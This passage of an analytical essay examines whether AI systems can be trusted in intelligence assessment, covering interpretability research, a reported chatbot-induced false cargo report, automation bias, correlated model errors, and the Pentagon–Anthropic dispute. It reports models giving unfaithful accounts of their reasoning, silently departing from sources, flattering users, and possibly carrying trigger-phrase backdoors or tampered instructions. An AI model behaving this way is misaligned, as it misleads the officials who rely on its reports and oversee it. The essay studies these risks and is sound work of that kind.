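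Researchers can change a model's computation as well as observe it, and nobody can examine an analyst in either way. When Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers found an internal representation of Texas. They replaced it with the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used the state as a step in reaching its answer. In another test, Haiku wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign that it had done any calculation.

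These were short questions with known answers, so the researchers could guess which step to look for. Experts would disagree about the intermediate steps in a missile estimate, so there would be no obvious step like "Texas" to look for. Anthropic also said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the captured part for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours for every 50 words, a hypothetical file of 20,000 words would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks, and longer if the effort grows faster than the length.

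Newer tools are quicker, but they may not answer a reviewer's question. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. An AI system read a conversation with the model and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for both models tested and for predictors from three developers.

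The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers tried to find a quirk that others had trained a model to hide. Behaviour that arises naturally seems to be harder to explain. The tools usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. In a missile estimate, a tool might detect "fuel delivery" and "imminent test" while the model writes "likely", and the reviewer still would not know whether the fuel delivery influenced that judgement.

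The two models were far smaller than the best models of 2026. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the predictor change anything inside them, since that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Methods like the one that replaced Texas with California might do better, but so far none of this work has established why a model reached a long judgment about a government's intentions.

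### What an argument is worth if it is not the cause

Haiku's description of carrying the 1 was a false account of how the model had reached 95, but anyone who doubts the sum can follow the description and confirm it. A text can therefore be wrong about what caused a judgment, and so fail as an explanation, but still justify the judgment by giving grounds for thinking it true.

Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had an important idea about a class of functions as he stepped onto a bus. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it, and he could not explain where it had come from. Other mathematicians didn't need to know, because they could check the proof.

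A reviewer can check much of an intelligence assessment in this way too, including whether the intercepted call mentions fuel, whether fuel arrived before earlier tests, and whether the conclusion follows. She can do this whether an analyst or a machine wrote the argument, and regardless of what produced the conclusion. The new-dependence view is overstated on this point, because an AI system's written argument is as open to criticism as an analyst's.

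But an estimate, unlike a proof, can mislead by leaving out evidence. Suppose that 12 of the 40 reports in the missile file point to a test, another 12 point to a routine exercise, and the rest are irrelevant. A writer who starts from the conclusion that it is a test could cite just the first 12, and every citation would be accurate. The reviewer would have to read the other 28 reports to discover the omission.

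A president who has time only to notice that an argument looks convincing should still care how the writer arrived at it. Suppose the president initially thinks a test is 50% likely. A writer who follows the evidence produces a convincing case for a test 90% of the time when one is coming and 20% of the time when none is. After reading such a case, the president should think a test is 82% likely (0.45 / 0.55). If the second rate is 60% instead of 20%, and the first is still 90%, the president should think a test is only 60% likely (0.45 / 0.75). These numbers are made up, but they show why a convincing case is weaker evidence when the writer could have argued either side. Language models and some analysts are very good at arguing either side.

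The real cause of an estimate matters again when the situation changes. If the system cited fuel, the president will expect the estimate to fall when the fuel trucks leave. It may not fall if the system was actually responding to the secretary of state's opinion. The reviewer could have approved every sentence of the original argument and still not know what would change the conclusion.

Sometimes a good judgment comes with no argument. The CIA's *Thinking and Writing* retells Malcolm Gladwell's story of experts who agreed that a supposedly ancient sculpture was a fake but could not explain how they knew. An analyst's hunch or an unexplained number from an AI system leaves a president with only a track record to check. A written argument gives a reviewer something to test, even if it doesn't reflect how the judgment was actually reached.

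### Sources and alternatives in AI output

Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources and assess plausible rival explanations. Readers can test a justification only if it reports its sources accurately, and models sometimes misreport theirs.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handle sources with opposing content when the task is to stay faithful to the source. In 65.1% of its reasoning records, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The figure was 96.7% for socially sensitive safety topics. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without knowing the original instruction would have thought it responsible. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, most often departed from the source without mentioning the change in its reasoning, which discussed the document's structure instead.

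A model's habit of toning down false statements could do real damage in intelligence work, where files are full of false statements that matter because somebody made them. If a foreign government's radio claims that the United States is about to attack, the claim is probably untrue, but it may be meant to prepare the public for a missile test. An analyst has to report exactly what the broadcast said before judging it. A model that tones down the broadcast destroys evidence, even if the same behavior might seem reasonable in a public chatbot.

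Clear instructions can help, at least with simple questions. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted the correct answer to a question. When told to answer only from the document, the models did so 95% to 99% of the time. The Claude result probably differed because of the content, since training gives a model more reason to resist a source on a sensitive topic than on a plain matter of fact. An agency would therefore have to test a model on material like the agency's own, including propaganda and threats.

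A model can easily add a paragraph on the possibility of a routine exercise, which would appear to meet the Directive's requirement to assess rival explanations. The reviewer can check whether the alternative is serious and whether the evidence against it is sound, but she can't tell from the paragraph whether considering it affected the conclusion. Analysts have the same weakness. Heuer writes in his CIA chapter that they typically form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit, and the CIA was not very open-minded about rockets as an explanation for Iraq's tubes.

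These experiments measured single skills, not complete estimates. A better test would mix estimates by analysts and by AI systems, hide who wrote which, and have reviewers trace every citation and score the treatment of alternatives. The agencies already score analysts' papers against Directive 203 in their evaluation programmes, so they could run such a test without a new standard.

### Which mistakes a reviewer can expect

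The experiments do not support the new-dependence view's sharp contrast between an analyst's reasoning and a machine's. People and models both give plausible reasons that sometimes have little to do with the real cause, and both can sometimes describe quite well how they weighed evidence. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to explain how it reached a long estimate. The analyst's remaining advantage is that her reviewers are also human and may know where to look for her mistakes.

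Heuer's CIA book defines cognitive biases as consistent and predictable mental errors, so a reviewer can learn a list of them to look for. The National Academies likewise warn that experts who lack orderly feedback tend to become overconfident. But such a list can mislead a reviewer. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored were underconfident, so correcting for overconfidence would have made their forecasts worse.

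Being human also helps a reviewer less than one might expect in judging what influenced an analyst. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that most of the factors they expected to influence people in their studies had no effect, and that their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' own reports. If the psychologists who designed the experiments could not identify these influences reliably, a busy reviewer probably cannot either.

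Some AI errors are ones a tired programmer might make. One model that Karvonen and colleagues studied misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers because two terms in the code had the misleading names "max" and "min". With neutral names, it made the error once in 30 answers. But the researchers also found a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave when it converted code into the programming language MATLAB, apparently because sine waves are so common in MATLAB examples. It never did this with two other languages. Few reviewers of a missile estimate would think to check whether the system had replaced the real vehicle counts with more typical ones.

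Reviewers could learn such habits, as Heuer learned people's, but what they learn about one model may not apply to the next, although next year's analysts will have the same psychology as this year's. In Young's experiment, two models from the same developer, DeepSeek, differed by 15 percentage points in how often they acknowledged a hint, and two from the Qwen family differed by 12. An agency that replaces its model every few months may have to learn each new model's mistakes from scratch.

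## Whether speed and shared models defeat the old checks

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story on CNN on 18 September. An old check did work in this case, but very late. Speed and shared models may differ from older problems only in degree, but the incident shows how much that difference can matter.

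### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to the Israeli news site Ynetnews, which retold CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command put this intelligence into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered both the mistake and the chatbot's role in it.

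Accounts differ on who mixed the open and secret material. In most, the chatbot did, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied both kinds. An analyst who chose the material would at least have known what it was. If the software retrieved some of it, the analyst may have sent out a conclusion based on evidence that no person had read.

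The whole story rests on unnamed sources. Four people told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's wording, shows that fewer people confirmed the details. Two said that armed troops were preparing to board, and one of those two and another person said that planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but The Indian Express and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* attributed those statements to two people. Intelligence agencies made the same mistake when they attributed Curveball's story to multiple sources.

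The Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and TechRadar notes that there is no information about which checks the report went through before it circulated. The remark about a war is one person's guess at how China would have reacted to a boarding that never took place.

The error probably went unnoticed mainly because the report was in the standard format. Military officers are used to relying on reports in that format, and they apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A line saying so would have given them a reason to check the manifest sooner.

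Human sources can have the same effect. In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three former intelligence officers recall articulate, well-placed sources who filled gaps in their knowledge with inference. Their reports "sailed through review" for months. AI makes this polish much easier to produce. In the past, someone who could write a convincing intelligence report had usually learned to assess the evidence for one, but a chatbot can give anyone's findings the right headings and tone.

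Officials caught the mistake by going back to the evidence, the first of the six checks. They did not need to know how the chatbot worked internally, so this case gives little support to the claim that checks fail when an AI's reasoning can't be inspected. But they checked when the operation was about to begin. US officials told CNN that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before people act on it, so the next such report might not get the same scrutiny.

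One near miss also can't show how often AI-assisted reports are wrong, or whether they are wrong more often than reports written without AI. A source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no figure to compare with the agencies' earlier record.

### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

American officers had to judge false machine warnings under much greater time pressure during the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack. None had detected one, and within minutes the officers concluded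 the warning was false.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made warning displays show constantly changing numbers of missiles heading for the United States. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed no attack. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less. Few leaders have faced a shorter deadline, yet the check worked because, years earlier, engineers had built separate sensors and officers had practised comparing them. The errors also had causes that could not affect every system at once. A faulty chip could put missiles on a display but could not make a distant radar detect them.

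By comparison, the officials dealing with the Chinese ship had plenty of time. A cargo ship travels at roughly the speed of a bicycle, and a navy can follow one for days. They faced no physical deadline like a missile's flight time unless the ship was about to unload, which none of CNN's sources is known to have claimed. But they lacked an obvious second sensor. In 1979 the satellite and radar data remained separate from the false display, so officers could compare them. The 2026 report combined open and secret material into a single conclusion, so its readers could not see whether the two conflicted.

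The comparison somewhat favours the older system, because radar can detect missiles in the air but no sensor can detect a foreign leader's intentions. For questions about intentions, the best preparation would be to decide in advance which reports someone must read in the original before a leader acts.

### The strike on the school in Minab

In late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and other newspapers.

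The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database for developing targets, and the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database, reportedly using images that were seven years old. These details come from press reports about the investigation, so they are less certain than the strike itself.

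The role of AI is even less certain. According to earlier press reports, Anthropic's Claude model was part of Palantir's targeting system, the Maven Smart System, and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Decoder does not report that the school was one of them. An unread note, unconnected databases and old images could have led to the same strike even if people had chosen every target.

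The note did not go missing for lack of time either, because the military had more than six years to pass it on. The failure resembles one before the Iraq war, when the DIA declared a source a fabricator but left his report in circulation. Speed may have mattered at the end, though. The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and that the offices overseeing human review of lethal decisions were short of money.

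Some targeting experts think AI could prevent such mistakes. A program could compare every proposed target with public maps and send a person any mismatch, such as a site marked as a naval facility on one map and a school on another. It could do this without understanding anyone's intentions, and it could check thousands of targets in the time a reviewer needs for a few. However, public maps can also be wrong or out of date, and an enemy could add a false school to one.

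### Who decides how long checking takes

The war with Iran shows how much AI can speed up military work. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes AI combining targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Software made this pace possible, but commanders decided to strike that many targets that quickly.

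They could also have used some of the new capacity for checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that saved this much labour could assign a few hundred people to check the results and still use far fewer people than before.

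Intelligence leaders have so far put more public emphasis on speed. CIA director John Ratcliffe said, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," in the speech covered by *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" intended to remove bureaucratic barriers. Some of those barriers may be pointless, but someone in a hurry can also mistake a useful check, such as a requirement to read the original manifest, for a pointless barrier.

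Leaders have also chosen haste without AI, which supports the continuity view. The agencies wrote the 2002 Iraq estimate in about three weeks because Congress wanted it during a debate about war.

Leaders set the deadlines, but they aren't entirely free to allow more time for checking. US officials argue that the country must not fall behind China in military AI, and a leader who expects a rival to act within an hour has good reason not to spend a day checking. AI also makes shorter deadlines seem reasonable. If a system can draft a report in ten minutes, an analyst who asks for three days has to justify the delay. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology was already increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

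The time available to review each paper can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose an office's analysts write ten papers a week and its one reviewer works 40 hours, or four hours per paper. If AI helps the same analysts write 50 papers a week, each gets 48 minutes. With the same software, the office could instead keep writing ten papers and move some analysts to reviewing, which would give each paper more scrutiny than before.

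*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity chief as saying that National Security Agency tasks that take days or weeks will be done "much faster" with AI. If a linguist gets through a week's intercepts in a day, she could spend the other four days questioning what they mean. Leaders could benefit in the same way. The Cipher Brief imagines an ambassador who, with 30 minutes before a meeting, uses AI to test an assumption against other scenarios and then receives a validated assessment. But the article also notes that an analyst who gets results from AI in seconds may still wait hours or days for other people to validate the sources. In 30 minutes, the ambassador could ask far more questions than an old briefing allowed, but nobody would have time to check most of the answers.

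### Whether people check a machine's advice

Extra time helps only if people use it to look for mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, could keep them from looking. Some officials who spoke to CNN worried about this bias, particularly among younger analysts who are used to AI tools.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice in a military task. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five images and then judged ten more, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After most of these judgments, an adviser recommended an answer and the participant could switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst,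 whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether the advice was right.

People who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, how often they switched depended on their background in AI, a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience using it. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with somewhat more 25%, and those with the most 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

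Those figures include switches made on correct advice, so they are not rates of automation bias. Participants also had good reason to want help, since on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice images right, hardly better than tossing a coin. The most knowledgeable participants switched less, but something other than their knowledge may explain this, because the researchers did not assign people's backgrounds at random.

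Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, which is how one would want a leader to respond. The civilians hardly responded to the information about testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets.

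Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, though they acknowledge they haven't proved it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. They also took the test three years later, when people had more experience with AI. And identifying an aircraft in seven seconds is more like the work of a radar operator than that of a president reading an intelligence estimate.

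According to Defense One, researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

Better systems may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one system is wrong in 10% of its reports and its wary reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The leader then receives a false report 2% of the time. A better system is wrong in only 2% of its reports, but its reviewers have stopped looking carefully and catch only 10% of the errors, so the leader receives a false report 1.8% of the time. The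 second system makes a fifth as many errors, but the leader is hardly any safer.

People can also reject a machine when they should trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of AI could therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

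An agency could test how carefully its reviewers work by planting known errors in AI drafts and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The results would show whether the reviewers were still checking the drafts or had begun to approve whatever they received.

### When a second opinion comes from a similar model

A reviewer who doubts one system's answer might ask a second system. The second answer's value as a check depends on how often both systems are wrong on the same questions.

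Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 20% of 20% of cases, or 4%. If the second adviser is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 60% of 20% of cases, or 12%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Second adviser errs in 60% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
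| They disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 5.9% | 14.3% |

The last row matters most to a president who has just heard two advisers agree. With one adviser, the chance of error was 20%. Agreement from a second adviser reduces it to about 6% if their errors are independent, but only to about 14% if they have similar weaknesses. Advisers with similar weaknesses also agree more often, 84% of the time instead of 68%, so they reassure the president more often even though their agreement is weaker evidence.

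Different language models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The models agreed substantially more often than that. When two Meta models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, probably because Meta had built one from a close relative of the other. Agreement tended to be higher between models with the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size.

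More accurate models also had more errors in common, so an agency that bought the two best models might get a less independent second opinion than it expected. Part of this result could come from the tests themselves, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. The study also measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which is different from the 60% in the example above. On a yes-or-no question, two advisers who are both wrong always give the same answer.

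Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. By contrast, if 15 advisers each answered yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

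On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The vote failed on 15.7%, and in about nine out of ten of those failures, some model had given the right answer. With so many models, one will sometimes be right by luck, and the researchers found no way to pick out the correct answer without already knowing it. But a president who receives only the result of a vote loses the warning a dissent would have given. An agency that consults several models should report their disagreements, as a National Intelligence Estimate does with disagreements among agencies.

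Both studies used questions with known answers, so models may not share errors to the same extent when judging a secret missile file. However, there is some reason to think that US agencies would use similar models. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel have used one platform, GenAI.mil. According to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

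### How this compares with human agencies

Human agencies also share errors, as several did when they relied on Curveball. Team B's members agreed partly because its organisers had picked people with similar views.

It is hard to say whether models share more errors than agencies do. Researchers can put the same thousand questions to two models in a day and count how often both are wrong. Few agencies could produce such a figure for themselves, because most don't track the accuracy of their forecasts. This favors the testability view, at least for questions with known answers. Before buying two models, an agency could measure how much their errors overlap, and choose a slightly less accurate second model because it makes different mistakes.

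Human disagreement has a different advantage: agencies have their own specialists, such as the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. If the department and the CIA had asked the same model about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and its answer had persuaded those experts, the government would have lost its best dissent. The experts could still have disagreed with the model, but automation bias would have made that less likely.

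A second model also helps little if it reads the same false evidence. The missile gap and the 1979 alarm both ended when people checked evidence that the original error could not have affected, such as satellite photographs or radar data. Someone worried about the Chinese ship could have asked a second chatbot to read the manifest, and it might have corrected the first. But if the manifest had been forged to hide the cargo, both chatbots could have given the same wrong answer, and an inspector at the ship's last port would have given a better second opinion.

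## Whether a leader can judge an AI's motives and hold anyone responsible

A president who cannot check a missile estimate can still consider where it came from. In 1960 the Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and it gave the highest estimate of Soviet launchers. Leaders have long judged advisers by their institutional interests and loyalties, whether they brought unwelcome news in the past, and how they react to hard questions. Leaders can also dismiss an adviser who misled them. An AI system has no budget or career to protect, which removes some reasons to distrust it but also leaves leaders without some of the ways they control advisers.

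### Judging an adviser from the outside

Hardwig thought a layperson could choose between disagreeing experts only by non-rational means. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, was more hopeful, and in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including academic degrees), signs of self-interest or bias, and track records.

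Goldman thought that people who cannot follow an argument can still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more, though Goldman conceded that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is. Answering every objection is very weak evidence that a language model is well informed, because it can produce a fluent reply within seconds whether or not the reply is good. When a human briefer hesitates before answering, the president at least has a reason to ask again.

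Goldman also warned that followers who only repeat their teacher's opinion add no evidence for it, and the same may be true of models from a single developer. Track records and outside appraisals are easier to use with machines, since an agency can score a system's forecasts and pay someone else to test it.

Interests are harder to use in judging an AI's estimates. A president could guess from the Air Force's interests which way its estimates would err. The company that trains a model wants the agency to renew its contract, so it gains if officials find the system impressive and pleasant to use, but that doesn't tell the president whether the system will overestimate or underestimate missiles.

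Leaders are not very good at judging people's motives either. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 people, who correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Apparent loyalties can mislead too. From 1944, Kim Philby ran the British section that worked against Soviet espionage while he was a Soviet agent. A president who relies on an AI instead of a human adviser therefore loses less ability to judge motives than it might seem.

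### Advice that pleases the listener

Advisers who want to keep their jobs may tell leaders what they want to hear. AI models can also be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A model can learn to do this without having any ambition, because developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people like agreement.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Its standard tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

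*SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested three models by disputing their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers to agree in 58% of cases. The change corrected a mistake in 43.5% of all cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 14.7%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants in its experiments rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more, which suggests that a president may not notice when a model flatters them. However, that study used personal questions rather than estimates, and developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies.

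Sycophancy weakens a familiar way of testing an adviser. A president who asks "Are you sure?" expects a good analyst to hold firm when her evidence is sound. If a model often backs down whether or not it was right, the president learns little from its change of mind. Analysts can back down too, as some may have done when officials kept asking the same questions about Iraq in 2002.

An agency can measure this fault in a model by running the missile file with a note that the president expects a test, then with a note that the president doubts it. In a made-up example, the average estimate is 74% with the first note and 61% with the second, so changing the president's stated opinion moves the estimate by 13 points. The agency can also leave that opinion out of the file, whereas analysts in 2002 could not have avoided knowing what the White House thought about Iraq. However, the system may still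 pick up the president's opinion from news reports.

### Leanings in foreign policy

A model may also favour some policies regardless of who is asking. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested seven models for this with 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. All seven treated countries differently to some degree, and often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

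These models are now old, so the ranking does not show how current ones compare. The scenarios also tested what models recommend a country should do, whereas an intelligence assessment describes what is true or likely. A model that tends to recommend escalation might still estimate the chance of a missile test without bias. Most such scenarios have no agreed right answer, so a difference between two models does not show which one is biased.

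Even so, such leanings are easier to measure in a model than in an agency. A tester can change "China" to "Britain" in a scenario and compare the answers, which nobody could do with the Air Force in 1960. But the tester has to choose the right scenarios, because a leaning that appears in questions about alliances may not appear in questions about missiles.

### What British officials were willing to trust

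*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how far senior British officials would rely on intelligence that AI had helped produce. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute. Thirty people took part in interviews and focus groups. Sixteen senior officials also worked through an imaginary threat to an election, using invented output from a plausible machine-learning system.

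Without a robust process for vouching for AI systems, the decision-makers generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They also trusted AI-based findings more when non-AI sources confirmed them. In the missile case, they would have been more likely to believe a system that reported fuel trucks at the launch site than one that explained why the foreign leader had sent them.

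This caution makes sense, because someone can look at the photograph and count the trucks. But it doesn't show that analysts are any better at explaining causes. Mandel and Barnes had to leave such explanations out when they scored the Canadian analysts, so there may be no human record of explaining causes to compare.

The research had few participants, and they knew that researchers were watching them. It also ended in January 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The exercise would be worth repeating with current models and a question about another government's intentions.

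Hughes and colleagues recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, which would give leaders the third-party appraisal that Goldman described. They also proposed short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings, and thought these might become unnecessary as officials grew more comfortable with AI. But officials can grow comfortable with a system through habit, even without evidence that it works.

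### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government had to decide whether to trust the company behind a model whose workings it could not inspect. Its intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

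Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the justification. He warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining issue was whether the company could be trusted, so officials were judging the model by its maker's apparent motives. Their evidence was Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon in the press and a question one of its executives had asked about an operation.

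Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no reasonable basis to infer that a company that had argued openly about contract terms would secretly sabotage its product. She also noted that Michael had written to Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to an agreement.

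On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law does not require malice, and that it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation. The court cited an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had attributed this to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

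The appeals court's question is the more useful one for a leader, because an honest company can still supply an unreliable model. But unreliability gives the Pentagon little reason to single out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that AI models are generally black boxes, and that the government's lawyer suggested the main issue was trust.

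Opinion outside the courts is divided. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials called the Pentagon's procedure a "sham process" in which the reasons came after the decision. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

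### Whether anyone could alter the advice unseen

Michael feared "hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what officials type into it. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. The government therefore argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version.

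Testing a new version should reveal a general bias, but it could miss a deliberate backdoor. If a model gives false answers only when a prompt contains a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including that phrase. An agency has the same difficulty detecting a spy on its own staff, because the spy does honest work on nearly everything.

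An official could more simply edit the standing instructions that a system receives with every question. One added instruction to be sceptical of routine exercises could raise every missile estimate. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed because the replies were so odd, but they might not have noticed a shift of ten percentage points in an estimate.

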